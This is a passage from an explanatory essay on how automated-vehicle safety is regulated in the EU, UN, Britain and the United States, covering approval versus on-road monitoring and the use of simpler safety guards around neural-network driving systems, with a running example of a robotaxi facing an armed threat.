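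Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is, and it presumes no single approach is better. So in the running example, the manufacturer would be the first to decide what such a driver does on seeing a rifle. The authority could reject that answer, but it would have no official answer to compare it with.

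The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already applies to fully automated vehicles. The "critical scenarios" that manufacturers must consider include edge cases, which the regulation describes as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. But the car only has to handle critical scenarios that are "reasonably foreseeable". After the attacks on Waymo's riders, a manufacturer could hardly call hostile people unforeseeable. A threat that nobody has imagined is unforeseeable almost by definition, so it is covered only by a separate requirement that the car should not increase the overall risk compared with manual driving.

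Before approval, the authority spot-checks whether the manufacturer's argument is understandable and logical, whether the tests cover a reasonable range of scenarios, and whether the car matches the documents. If the authority is satisfied, the law treats the remaining risk as acceptable for the system to enter service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

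The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer relying on driving alone would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that limit. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times as far as Waymo has driven. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) keeps a cap of 1,500 new registrations per vehicle type per year for everything except automated parking. A company that registered 1,500 cars each January and ran them 12 hours a day would need about two and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The cap limits how many people a hidden fault can affect, but it also means the cars take longer to drive enough hours to reveal the fault.

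Several details of the 2022 regulation would matter in the standing example. The car must adapt to safety risks and give the highest priority to protecting human life, which is broad enough to justify an escape, but a table of example responses pairs "Lead vehicle stopped" with "Decelerate, stop". The regulation requires a way for passengers to make the car stop but not a way to make it leave. Once the car has entered a minimal risk condition, it can resume driving only after a check confirms that the cause has gone, though a remote operator may still ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

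Manufacturers must also report newly identified scenarios, including "previously unanticipated" ones, within a month, but only when they have changed the vehicle to fix a significant safety problem. If a vehicle makes a neat stop that was wrong and nobody recognises the error, the manufacturer will not change the vehicle to fix it, so this rule does not require a report.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilot schemes starting earlier.

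The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a car that breaks a rule in a rare emergency can still qualify. British road law is also more flexible than the standing example implies. For instance, drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. After an incident, government inspectors can investigate what went wrong without assigning blame. Regulators can separately fine the company responsible for how the car drives, or restrict its authorisation.

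In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. NHTSA mostly acts once cars are on the road, by investigating defects that create an unreasonable risk, and it needn't wait for an injury. Waymo recalled its cars without a known collision, but only after they had driven past stopped school buses.

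NHTSA asked the public in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the UN template would suit American law. The United States is expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why it can't. Federal policy is generally moving towards lighter rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes federal agencies pursuing "regulatory relief" for manufacturers in the first half of the year. NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident reporting for three years, with reduced requirements focused on safety-critical information.

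In California, a company needs a permit before it can run driverless cars. Under rules from 2018, it had to certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict a permit quickly, as it did with Cruise's driverless service and Waymo's freeway driving. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

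The same state law lets emergency officials tell a company to clear an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This is the only rule described here that clearly fits a situation with a gunman. It could protect cars that would arrive later, but not the first car, because that car has only three seconds to react.

### Approve first and learn on the road?

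People who favour approving automated cars and then monitoring them can argue that requiring complete evidence first would be worse. Nobody can supply complete evidence about threats that nobody has described, so that requirement would keep every automated car off the road. By Waymo's own comparison, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the 271 million miles they have driven. Monitoring also finds problems that nobody thought to test for. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation of this technology".

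Critics object that this turns public roads into the test site, exposing pedestrians who, unlike a driverless taxi's passengers, did not choose to take part. They also object that companies assess their own safety arguments. The company writes the top claim, selects the evidence and decides which doubts to list, and it has a financial reason to leave some out. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asked for independent assessment by the agency or outside experts. The engineering paper *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) warns against a "checklist" mentality, in which developers merely state that they have followed the standards and regulations.

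Independent review seems clearly worth having. A reviewer can't create the missing evidence for the fourth claim, but can stop a company from writing as though that evidence existed. Consumer Reports also points out that comparison with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. Reviewers need such criteria as much as companies do.

Approval and monitoring only partly explain how other technologies became safe. Railways improved their signalling after crashes. But Bloomfield and Rushby explain that for the most critical computer-controlled systems, engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, which testing alone can't demonstrate. Engineers therefore also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and how it could fail. They used monitoring in addition to that understanding, which nobody yet has for a large neural network.

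Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing with new technologies when society can tolerate some failures, but not when a failure would be irreversible on a large scale. A single taxi stopping in the wrong place is closer to a tolerable failure, while a fault that affects thousands of cars on the same day is harder to classify.

Monitoring is also slow when the event is rare. At the assumed rate of armed threats, Waymo's fleet would have to respond well to every threat for about 17 months to show with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than a tenth of such cases. If threats were ten times rarer, this would take about 14 years. Waymo would have replaced its software many times by then, and any failure in the meantime could kill someone.

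Better reporting would make monitoring more useful, but not faster. Consumer Reports wants each report to include the miles driven and whether the car left its operational design domain, entered a minimal risk condition or used remote assistance. These reports would still cover only crashes and other known incidents, so a company would need something like the comparison with police records to find cases where a car stopped neatly beside a gunman.

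### Trusting the learned parts less

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on the claims that are hardest to support. In what they call the "trustworthiness" approach, developers try to justify confidence in the neural network itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the "dependability" approach, in which developers place little trust in the network and surround it with simpler systems, such as the safety filters described earlier, that check its behaviour and take over when necessary. Engineers can combine the two approaches and add several layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't lead directly to harm.

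They acknowledge that this is difficult for a car. A guard, like the safety monitors discussed earlier, usually needs machine learning to locate other road users, so it needs simpler or different guards of its own. It also needs well-defined requirements to recognise that something has gone wrong. For an unspecified threat, the need for requirements is the more serious problem, because nobody has written the rule that the guard would enforce.

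But a guard can sometimes enforce a different, useful rule, such as the earlier proposal to stop 20 m short of a stationary vehicle that half hides a person. The safety case then needs evidence only that the car detects a stopped vehicle and part of a pedestrian. The developer must also claim less, because the car may not escape and the rule doesn't address an attacker on a motorcycle.

Each guard can also conflict with other parts of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail when components that all work as required interact unexpectedly, much as Waymo's priority-vehicle features led its cars past school buses. A guard that makes the car stop 20 m short could stop it on a rail crossing, so engineers would have to test the guard together with the rest of the car.
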